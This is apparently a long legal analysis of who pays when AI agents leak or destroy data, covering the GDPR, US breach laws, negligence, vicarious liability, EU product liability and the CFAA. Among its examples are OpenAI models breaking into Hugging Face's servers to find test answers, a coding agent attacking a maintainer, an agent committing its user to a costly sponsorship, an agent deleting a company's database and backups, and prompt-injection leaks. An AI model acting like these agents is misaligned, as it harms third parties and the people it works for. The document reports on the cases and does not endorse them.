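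The CJEU decided in the Bulgarian tax case that fear of future misuse can count as damage. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, adds that the fear must be well-founded and specific. The electronics shop's customer could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk, because nobody seemed to have read the paperwork. By contrast, in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), from September 2025, a bank employee had sent details of a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew the applicant. The court accepted that annoyance and similar feelings can be damage if the person proves them and their consequences.

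These decisions on harm apply directly to breaches caused by agents, because they concern what happened to the person whose data leaked, whether an employee or software sent it. In England, the Court of Appeal reached similar conclusions in *Farley v Paymaster* in August 2025, after a pension administrator posted police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The court rejected any threshold of seriousness but required fears to be objectively reasonable.

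National courts set the amounts, which tend to be small. In a case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in November 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control over personal data alone. If 100,000 German customers each recovered that much, a shop would owe €10 million. Few people sue for €100, however. Only several hundred of the 6 million people affected by the Bulgarian breach sued. One of them sought €510, and the total would have exceeded €3 billion if all 6 million had won that amount.

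A controller is liable for harm from any processing that breaks the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or went outside the controller's lawful instructions. Where both are responsible, each owes the customers the full amount, so the customers can choose whom to sue. Whoever pays can recover the other's share under Article 82(5). If a court awards €1 million and the vendor was 40 per cent responsible, the shop can pay the customers and claim €400,000 from the vendor. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the shop bears the whole sum.

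This right of recovery covers only compensation that a company has paid to the people affected. The shop therefore cannot use it to recover the cost of investigators, letters or lost business, which, judging by IBM's figures, make up the larger part of most bills. The right also applies only between companies involved in the same processing. Hugging Face would struggle to use it against OpenAI, because the two were not handling the data together, and would probably have to bring another claim, such as negligence.

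### Fines

Article 83 sets two maximum levels of fine. Breaches of Articles 28 and 32 to 34, which cover processors, security and notification, carry fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of the basic principles in Article 5 carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent, again whichever is higher. Keeping data secure is both one of those principles and a duty under Article 32, so a regulator may be able to penalise the same leak under either article. The two maximum fines would be €10 million and €20 million for a shop with a turnover of €50 million, and €40 million and €80 million for a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion.

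Actual fines are usually far below the ceiling. Regulators must consider how serious the breach was, what the company did to limit the damage, and whether it reported the breach itself. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU ruled that a company can be fined only if it was at least negligent. A deployer that tested its agent, restricted its access and reported promptly therefore has a reasonable chance of a small fine or none. It could still owe compensation unless it proves that it was not responsible.

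Regulators can fine vendors too. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million, its first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR. Attackers had used an account without multi-factor authentication (a login check that needs more than a password) to get into a subsidiary that supplied software to the National Health Service, and had taken data on 79,404 people. In October 2025 the ICO fined two companies in the outsourcing group Capita a total of £14 million for a breach that affected 6.6 million people. Of that total, £6 million was for Capita Pension Solutions, which handled data for hundreds of pension schemes.

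Both cases show what might lead the ICO to fine an agent vendor, although neither involved an AI agent. Each company had failed to secure its own systems, which a regulator can establish without deciding how to judge a model's behaviour. A vendor whose agent followed a malicious email despite sensible precautions would be harder to fine. Spain received its first notification of an agent-driven breach only in September 2026, so it may be some time before fines make this clearer.

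### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. All 50 states have breach-notification laws, which mostly divide the duties as Europe does. A company that owns the data must tell the people affected, while a company that holds it for someone else must tell the owner. Since January 2026, California law has required the owner to notify residents within 30 days, with some exceptions.

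These laws cover fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. In California, a name counts only when combined with something sensitive, such as a social security number or medical information, although an email address with its password also counts. If the shop's agent leaks names and order histories, the shop may have to report the leak in Europe but not in California. California also exempts data that an "employee or agent" obtains in good faith for the company's purposes, as long as the data is not disclosed further. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts for the company, and a court would have to decide whether the exemption could cover software.

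California also gives consumers a claim that requires no proof of loss. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), they can seek between $107 and $799 each per incident, or their actual loss if that is higher. The state raised the original range of $100 to $750 for inflation in 2025. The claim covers only residents of California, so the possible bill for a leak of 100,000 people's records depends heavily on where they live:

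| Californians among the 100,000 | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10.7 million | $79.9 million |
| 12,000, roughly the state's share of the US population | $1.28 million | $9.59 million |

Consumers can recover these totals only if the leaked data was of the sensitive kinds and unencrypted, and the leak resulted from the company's failure to maintain reasonable security. They must also give the company 30 days to fix the violation, though improving security after a breach does not count as a fix. Most cases settle for much less than the maximum. The maximum still matters in negotiations, because a class of customers who cannot show any loss can threaten a company with millions of dollars in damages. In Europe, each customer would have to prove some harm.

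Consumers can bring the CCPA claim against a "business", which the statute defines much as the GDPR defines a controller, but with size thresholds that exclude many small firms. This again suggests that the deployer would be the defendant. The claim doesn't necessarily require a hacker. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), a federal court in California let customers pursue it over the bank's alleged sharing of their data with advertising trackers. Customers could use the same reasoning against a shop whose agent used its authorized access to send out their bank details.

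Federal enforcement depends on the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats poor security as an unfair practice and misleading promises about security as a deceptive one. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, so it imposes an order that may last 20 years and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Health regulators can penalise hospitals and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

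State attorneys general often obtain more money, and they can pursue developers and vendors as well as deployers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on consumer protection law, which requires no contract between the developer and the victims. In an earlier case, hackers stole data in 2020 from Blackbaud, which supplies fundraising software to charities, schools and hospitals. A federal court let consumers argue that Blackbaud was itself a "business" under the CCPA, and the company settled with 49 states and the District of Columbia for $49.5 million in October 2023, more than three years after the attack. By then many of its 13,000 affected customers had already written to their own donors and patients at their own expense.

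## Negligence, and when a company answers for its agent's acts

The GDPR mainly compensates people rather than companies, and few US states have anything like California's fixed-sum claim for consumers. Many Americans whose data leaks therefore need a different claim, as does a business such as Hugging Face, which had to rebuild servers after another company's agent broke in. That claim is usually negligence, which makes a company liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence doesn't require a contract, so a victim can sue a developer it has never dealt with.

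According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in England has to prove four things, and US courts use much the same list:

1. Duty: the defendant had to take care to protect the claimant from this kind of harm.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. Causation: that carelessness led to the loss, in a way that was foreseeable.
4. Damage: the loss is of a kind that courts compensate.

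Claims against deployers tend to fail on damage, because many people whose data leaks cannot show a loss a court will recognise. Claims against developers often fail earlier, on duty or foreseeability, because a developer can argue that it did not know how a distant customer would use a general-purpose model. That argument is much weaker if the developer ran the agent itself.

### The duty to protect data

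A deployer's duty to protect the data it holds has good support in some US states. A leading decision is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. Thieves stole the social security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used them to file false tax returns. The employees said UPMC had required them to provide the data and then stored it without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks.

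Two lower courts dismissed the claim. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and thought no accepted standard existed for protecting data. The supreme court disagreed, holding that UPMC had created a risk by collecting the data and keeping it on computers connected to the internet, and that anyone who creates a risk in this way must take reasonable care. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty, because poor security of the kind the employees alleged gives thieves an obvious opportunity. The court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

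Other courts have been less willing to recognise this duty. In 2010 an Illinois appeal court rejected a claim by more than 1,700 former school employees after a mailing to each of them disclosed their personal information. A badly configured email agent might cause much the same kind of disclosure. Illinois later added a security requirement to its data-breach statute, and in 2023 an appeal court there accepted that a duty existed.

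The reasoning in *Dittman* applies well to a deployer. A shop that connects an agent to its customer database has created a risk by its own act, just as UPMC did. The reasoning also applies to a developer that runs its own agent, as OpenAI did when it chose to test its models' hacking skills. It is a weaker basis for suing a developer whose model reached the shop through a vendor, because that developer did not choose the database or connect the agent to it.

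The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, drew a similar distinction in July 2026. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is not binding. But Whittaker, who advised on it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

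The taskforce thought that the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty to third parties if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to spot and harmful. It thought the developer of a general-purpose model was unlikely to owe a duty when someone else put the model to an unforeseeable or poorly tested use. A&O Shearman describes application developers and deployers as the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to their own customers but unable to recover from the developer of the underlying model.

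A vendor may also take on a duty by fixing its product. The taskforce suggested that an application developer that issues updates to address risks is more likely to have assumed responsibility for those risks. This could increase the liability of a company like Salesforce when it repairs Agentforce, but A&O Shearman doubts that it would discourage many repairs, because leaving a known weakness open makes both a loss and a finding of carelessness more likely.

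### Losses that courts do not compensate

Courts in both countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. If a builder carelessly cuts a power cable, hundreds of businesses may lose a day's trade, and courts worry about making the builder liable for all of it. A data breach seldom injures anyone or damages property, so this rule can defeat a claim even if the defendant was plainly careless.

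Pennsylvania's version of the economic loss rule is fairly generous to plaintiffs. In *Dittman*, the court allowed claims for financial loss if the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of any contract. Business groups supporting UPMC told the court that most states apply the rule more broadly. The difference could decide a claim like Hugging Face's, since most of its known costs were for staff, specialists and replacement systems. Hugging Face had no contract covering the intrusion, which helps under Pennsylvania's approach but may not help in a state that bars all claims for purely financial loss.

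In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that courts should relax the rule for AI. Developers would have to take care to avoid economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into another company's computers would be a natural example. The proposal would help victims like Hugging Face without making developers pay for every bad answer that costs somebody money, but courts have not yet adopted it.

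English courts usually allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss only if the defendant took responsibility for protecting the claimant from it. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim over a data breach after hackers attacked a chain of electronics shops. The judge saw no need for a separate duty of care where data-protection law already applied, and held that distress short of psychiatric illness does not count as damage in negligence. Such a customer would usually do better to claim under the UK GDPR, which covers distress.

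#### Concrete injury in US federal courts

Anyone who sues in a US federal court must also show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a US Treasury list. It had sent reports containing the alert to potential creditors for only 1,853 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021). The Supreme Court let those people sue, but not the other 6,332, whose alerts the agency had not sent to potential creditors. According to Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021), a risk of harm that never materialises is not enough.

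If an agent emails 1,000 customer records to a stranger, those customers resemble the 1,853 people whose reports were sent out. If it copies the records to an unprotected folder that nobody opens, they look more like the 6,332 whose reports were not sent. In a footnote, the Supreme Court also doubted that disclosure within a company would count as an injury, which would make it hard for users to sue over Meta's internal leak in March.

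The Congressional Research Service notes that this test binds only federal courts, so a claimant who fails it may still be able to sue in state court. Many data-breach claims end up in federal court anyway, because defendants can often move large class actions there.

### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test of carelessness comes from a case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when:

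B < P × L

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can read all 100,000 customer records but needs only the 5,000 for customers with open orders. Limiting its access to those 5,000 would cost $20,000 a year in engineers' time. Suppose the agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of leaking every record it can read, and that a leak costs each affected customer an average of $20. These figures are invented, but the method works with other figures.

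| | Full access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Records the agent can leak | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Customers' loss if it does | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a leak each year | 2% | 2% |
| Expected loss each year | $40,000 | $2,000 |

Narrowing access would reduce the loss from a leak by $1.9 million. With a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, that is an expected saving of $38,000 a year, which is more than the $20,000 burden, so the shop is careless if it leaves the access as it is. It would not be careless if the chance of a leak were below about 1.05 per cent, or if the average customer lost only $5, which would reduce the expected saving to $9,500 a year.

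A leak would also cost the shop money, for investigators and letters. Courts usually leave these costs out of L because they consider only the risk to other people. In 2000 the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat argued that courts should include them, because a sensible company would consider every loss that a precaution prevents. This would matter a great deal for data breaches, where the breached company's own costs make up most of IBM's average breach cost. If courts included those costs, the shop might have to narrow the agent's access even if its customers lost only $5 each.

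The formula also applies to a developer's decision to continue a test, such as OpenAI's after its monitoring alert of 27 June. The alert didn't increase the burden of stopping, but it should have raised OpenAI's estimate of P, so a pause that seemed excessive on 26 June could have been reasonable a day later.

Nobody has a reliable figure for P, and judges usually tell juries only that the defendant should have acted as a reasonable person would. The formula is still useful for comparing precautions. Narrowing an agent's access takes little effort and limits the damage from many kinds of failure, so a deployer that has not done it will struggle to justify the omission. Requiring a person to approve every action would be far more burdensome and would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

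#### Care while standards are forming

Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging. Without an accepted standard, each side's expert can disagree about whether a precaution was essential or excessive. The trial judge in *Dittman* had a similar worry about data security, but the supreme court let the claim go ahead. Calo also thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

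A deployer cannot excuse its carelessness by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand observed that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution. IBM found that most organisations with AI-related breaches lacked basic access controls, but on Hand's reasoning, that does not excuse a deployer that also lacks them.

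Claimants can draw a standard of care from regulators' advice, such as the AEPD's "rule of 2" for agents that work without human oversight. They can also use the taskforce's view that professionals are likely to be negligent if they put a client's confidential information into an AI system that does not keep it secure, or leave an AI system's output unsupervised. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may quote a company's own AI policies against it. Negligence is easier to argue against a shop that promises human review of every message but doesn't provide it.

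The standard of reasonable care will probably become stricter. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects that giving an agent wide autonomy with little oversight may look acceptable now but negligent once better practices are established. Courts should judge a company by the standards at the time of the breach, but hindsight is hard to avoid when the trial takes place several years later.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

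A company has to guard only against harm that it could reasonably foresee. This test is hard to apply to agents because, as Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI*, a developer cannot predict which mistake a model will make, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. If the law required either to foresee the exact sequence of events, hardly any claim would succeed.

Oxford Law Blogs (2024) suggested judging foreseeability by broad kinds of failure, such as an AI system pursuing goals that differ from the ones people gave it. On this approach, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI could have predicted that a model trained to find security weaknesses might escape and use them on somebody, not that it would attack Hugging Face's servers. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty, but argues that it doesn't show how to divide the blame between a developer and a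 user.

Published incidents make it harder for a company to claim that a breach surprised it. By September 2026, news organisations or developers had reported break-ins by models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. That month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a congressional committee that AI companies should be liable for what they build. Uren (2026) writes in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* that Bessent does not accept that these incidents were "AI magic". Uren considers them closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

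The date of each report affects what a developer should have foreseen. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, but The Wall Street Journal did not report it until September, so the incident is poor evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in July. OpenAI's own alert of 27 June is much better evidence. A developer that ran a similar test in December 2026 would be very unlikely to persuade a court that an escape was unforeseeable.

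This gives developers a reason not to disclose their failures, because each report can become evidence in a later case. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages them from both investigating and disclosing risks, and argues that no change to the liability rules would fully solve this. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

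### Proving the cause

Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. If an agent emails a customer file to a stranger, this test may be easy to meet, because with narrower access the agent would not have had the file. Connecting that email to a fraud six months later is harder, because the thief could have found the same bank details in another company's breach.

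Attackers complicate causation further, since they are usually the ones most obviously to blame. The taskforce compared AI developers with knife manufacturers, who know that some people will misuse knives but are not generally liable for stabbings. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer or deployer may still be liable for a bad actor's misuse if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse.

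The knife comparison would probably protect a developer whose general-purpose model helped an amateur hacker. It is less convincing for prompt injection, where the attacker exploits a weakness in a product that someone else is using properly. A vendor that knows about such a weakness can act on it, so failing to do so could bring the vendor within the second exception. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison even for ordinary misuse, because a powerful AI model could do far more widespread damage than a knife.

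Sometimes nobody can explain why an agent acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to know. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule that would let a claimant put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if an AI model does something closely resembling a crime or clearly fails to meet legitimate safety expectations.

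A&O Shearman reports that English courts may draw inferences in a claimant's favour if the defendant failed to keep relevant records. A deployer that deletes its agent's logs to save storage could therefore lose a case it would have won with them. Experts may also be able to rerun the agent with a different safeguard to test whether that safeguard would have prevented the leak, although the test would be less conclusive if the agent's steps vary between runs.

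### Treating an agent like an employee

A claimant could avoid much of this difficulty if courts treated AI agents like employees. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took reasonable care. If a clinic's receptionist carelessly sent a patient's records to a stranger, the patient would need to prove that the receptionist was careless, but not that the clinic was.

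The argument for extending this rule to AI agents is that an agent may do the same job as the receptionist. The clinic chooses the agent, instructs it and benefits from its work. If vicarious liability stopped when software replaced the receptionist, the patient would have a weaker claim because of a staffing decision they had no part in.

Yao draws a comparison with the US rule about employees who go off on a "frolic" of their own. An employer is liable for an employee who takes a small detour while making deliveries, but not for one who abandons the round to go on holiday. For an agent, liability would depend on when it departed from the task its user authorised, which a log of their exchanges could help to show. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Contacting the organisers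 was part of the task, but spending that much money probably was not.

The taskforce rejected vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts because, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person, and an AI system isn't one. An employer can still be liable if a human employee uses an agent carelessly. US law is less settled, but Frankfurt Kurnit notes that traditional agency law requires the agent to consent to act for someone, which also assumes the agent is a legal person.

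This objection is technical, and courts or legislators could get around it. But they would also need to decide what counts as carelessness by software, because vicarious liability depends on the employee having done something wrong. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent should check that it is staying within its limits, confirm important steps, disclose uncertainty and keep records. A court that examines whether the agent had such features, though, is close to asking whether the company that designed it was negligent.

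#### The limits shown by *Morrison*

Even if the law treated AI agents exactly like employees, a deployer would not be liable for every leak. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, was responsible for sending payroll data on 126,000 employees to its external auditors, according to a 2020 case note by the barristers' chambers 5RB. Skelton, who resented an earlier disciplinary warning, kept a copy and put it on the internet. Some of the employees sued, and the trial judge found that Morrisons was not itself at fault but was vicariously liable for what Skelton had done.

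The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to the auditors, and the court held that publishing it was not closely enough connected to that task. His job gave him the opportunity to leak the data, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable. The court also considered it highly relevant that he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than the company's business.

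This reasoning could help either side in a case about an agent. A deployer could say that it authorised its agent to read customer records but not to send them to strangers. A claimant could reply that an agent has no private life and was trying to complete its task, however badly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test OpenAI had set them. That is much closer to doing the job by forbidden means than to taking revenge on an employer.

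Some cases would be harder, such as one Yao describes in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. A human programmer who did this might seem to be acting out of spite, so an employer could cite *Morrison*. But the agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to respond to other developers and write blog posts, so the attack is easier to connect with its assigned task.

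Hospitals and employers have some duties that they cannot pass to anyone else, such as keeping patients and staff safe. The taskforce concluded that they are likely to be liable if an AI system causes harm covered by such a duty, even if they used the system carefully. In practice, this is close to vicarious liability. The rule may be little help after a leak, because the taskforce's examples concern safety, not confidentiality.

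### Blaming the AI

A company could still argue that its agent, not the company, caused the harm. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, describing the chatbot as a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

From January 2026, California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

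AB 316 changes less than it may seem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with the defence the bill bars, and stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case. Business groups had feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about how an AI system worked. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

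If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its models had acted on their own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen their escape. The two arguments may rely on much of the same evidence, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

In England, the taskforce reached a similar conclusion without new legislation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability would depend heavily on the system's abilities, how much autonomy it had and how closely someone should have supervised it.

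Both this conclusion and the taskforce's doubts about suing the developers of general-purpose models depend on foreseeability. A developer may be unable to foresee how thousands of customers will use its model, but it knows a good deal about an agent it is testing itself. In *AI liability enters the real world*, which considers the Hugging Face intrusion alongside the statement, Penningtons Manches Cooper expects disputes to depend on practical matters such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. The taskforce also acknowledged that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

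### Dividing the fault

More than one company may have been careless. Suppose an agent leaks a shop's customer file after reading a hidden instruction, and the customers prove losses of $1 million. A jury might put 50 per cent of the fault on the shop for giving the agent too much access, 30 per cent on the vendor for a weak filter and 20 per cent on the developer for failing to warn about a known flaw. If all three can pay, they contribute $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000.

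The rules for dividing fault matter most if one of them cannot pay. Joint and several liability works like the GDPR's rule, with each defendant owing the customers the full amount. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. If the vendor is bankrupt, the result might be:

| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Shop pays | $714,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer pays | $286,000 | $200,000 |
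| Customers go without | $0 | $300,000 |

The joint and several figures assume the shop and the developer split the vendor's share in proportion to their own fault. England generally uses joint and several liability, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a defendant who has paid recover a fair share from the others. US states differ. California, for example, uses joint and several liability for financial losses but only several liability for distress. Contracts between the shop, vendor and developer may change what they can recover from one another, but not what the customers can claim.

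A claimant's own carelessness reduces its damages too. If Hugging Face proved losses of $2 million and a court found it 25 per cent at fault for weaknesses in its systems, it would receive $1.5 million in England or California. In many other US states, a claimant who was mostly to blame recovers nothing. In a few, including Alabama and Virginia, a claimant who was at fault at all traditionally recovers nothing, so the choice of court could affect the award more than the exact percentage of fault.

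Courts have little experience setting these percentages for agents. Lior told Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Logs could show whether the shop ignored a warning or the vendor's filter failed, but the shop and vendor may hold most of them, in which case the customers would have to get them through the court.

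## Product liability, computer-misuse claims and proposals for strict liability

A victim who cannot prove that anyone was careless needs a claim that does not require that proof. The EU's product liability rules provide one, but they cover very few data leaks. The main US hacking statute covers much of the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion, but the victim has to show that someone meant to get in, which is difficult when software carried out the intrusion. These gaps have prompted proposals to make developers pay more often, in some versions without proof of fault.

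### Software as a product in the EU

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes it on the makers of defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether a program was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or on a remote server.

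An agent's vendor is therefore a manufacturer. The developer of the model inside the agent will often be a component maker, so a claimant may be able to sue the developer too. A deployer is usually neither, but a clinic that put its own name on a booking agent it had bought and presented itself as the maker would count as a manufacturer.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to learn after its release. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so an agent's unpredictability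 is a poor defence.

Suppose a family's home assistant reads an email containing a hidden instruction and deletes all their photographs. The family may struggle to show what went wrong inside the agent, so a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the family can show that one was likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes the family by blaming the attacker, and its terms of use cannot exclude the claim. The vendor could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may withhold this defence for some products.

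### Which data losses count

If the same agent had posted the photographs online, the family would probably have no claim under the directive, because it provides compensation for destroyed or corrupted data and a leak normally leaves the original intact. The recitals expressly distinguish destroyed data from leaked data. They also list privacy infringements and purely financial losses among the harms that do not create liability by themselves.

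The directive also excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they use it at home too. It excludes physical property only if people use it exclusively for work. If an agent destroyed a freelance designer's laptop and the client files on it, the designer might recover the cost of the laptop but not of the files. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

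| What the agent does | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes photographs that the family can download again free | Usually none, because there is no financial loss |
| Deletes a contact list that a designer uses for work and at home | No |
| Deletes a shop's order records | No |
| Posts a patient's medical records online | No, but the patient may have a GDPR claim |
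| Posts the records, and the patient develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, for the illness |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, as InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the dispute over AI attacks, notes. A claim by a European company in the position of PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database and backups, would fail both because it is a company and because it used the data for work. A breached company therefore cannot use the directive to recover its own costs, which make up the larger part of most bills.

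The European Commission planned a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. People whose data is leaked must rely on the GDPR and national law instead.

#### Enactment by member states

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, its residents cannot normally enforce the directive against a private company. They have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. They may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

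An agent on sale before the deadline stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Vendors update their software often, so courts may have to decide whether a particular update changed the agent enough to bring it under the new rules.

The UK is not bound by the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 implements the old one and does not name software as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

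### Suing under US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It is mostly a criminal statute, but it also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator. This claim suits companies better than product liability does, because the statute defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. Hugging Face's spending on investigators and new servers would be an example.

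Most private claims require a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face would probably pass that threshold easily, but the other services that OpenAI's models used might not. For example, three days of checking by an engineer whose time costs $800 a day comes to $2,400. Only the federal government can add up losses from related intrusions into different computers to reach the threshold.

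A company can count revenue it lost because its service was interrupted, but probably not revenue from customers who left later because they no longer trusted it. Claimants who rely on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages, not damages for distress. They must sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage. Counting from discovery helps companies that learn of a breach only when a developer reviews its old tests.

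#### Whose intent

The larger obstacle is intent, because the parts of the CFAA most relevant to a breach require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI told its models to enter Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such an incident under current law.

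Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out how strange this result is when he told a Senate hearing that published reports on the July attack would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows why victims feel that somebody should answer for the attack. But it leaves out the legal problem, which is that a court can recognise intent in an employee but not in an AI agent.

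The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argued to Johnson that, after several similar incidents, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. That argument would help in a negligence claim but is weaker under the CFAA, because knowing that an agent might break in is different from intending it to. Congress drew that distinction in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act to protect people who had strayed into a computer by mistake.

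A claimant might have a stronger case with evidence that a developer discovered its agent inside a stranger's system and let it continue, because the continued access would look intentional. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 probably doesn't show this, since it came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems.

State laws may be easier to use. California's computer-crime statute also lets victims sue, requires "knowing" access and has no $5,000 threshold, though a claimant would still have to show whose knowledge counts. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is a criminal law that requires both intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, so a prosecutor would face much the same problem.

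#### The bar on claims for negligent design

Since 2001, the CFAA has barred claims under the Act for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. A victim suing under the Act therefore cannot avoid the question of intent by arguing that the developer built its agent badly.

The bar matters most when a criminal uses someone else's AI model and cannot be found or cannot pay. The victim cannot sue the developer under the Act for failing to build a safer model, but can still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

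### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The most important ruling so far on AI agents and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) came in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can buy things for its user. It objected to the agent's covert entry into private customer accounts. On 5 August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

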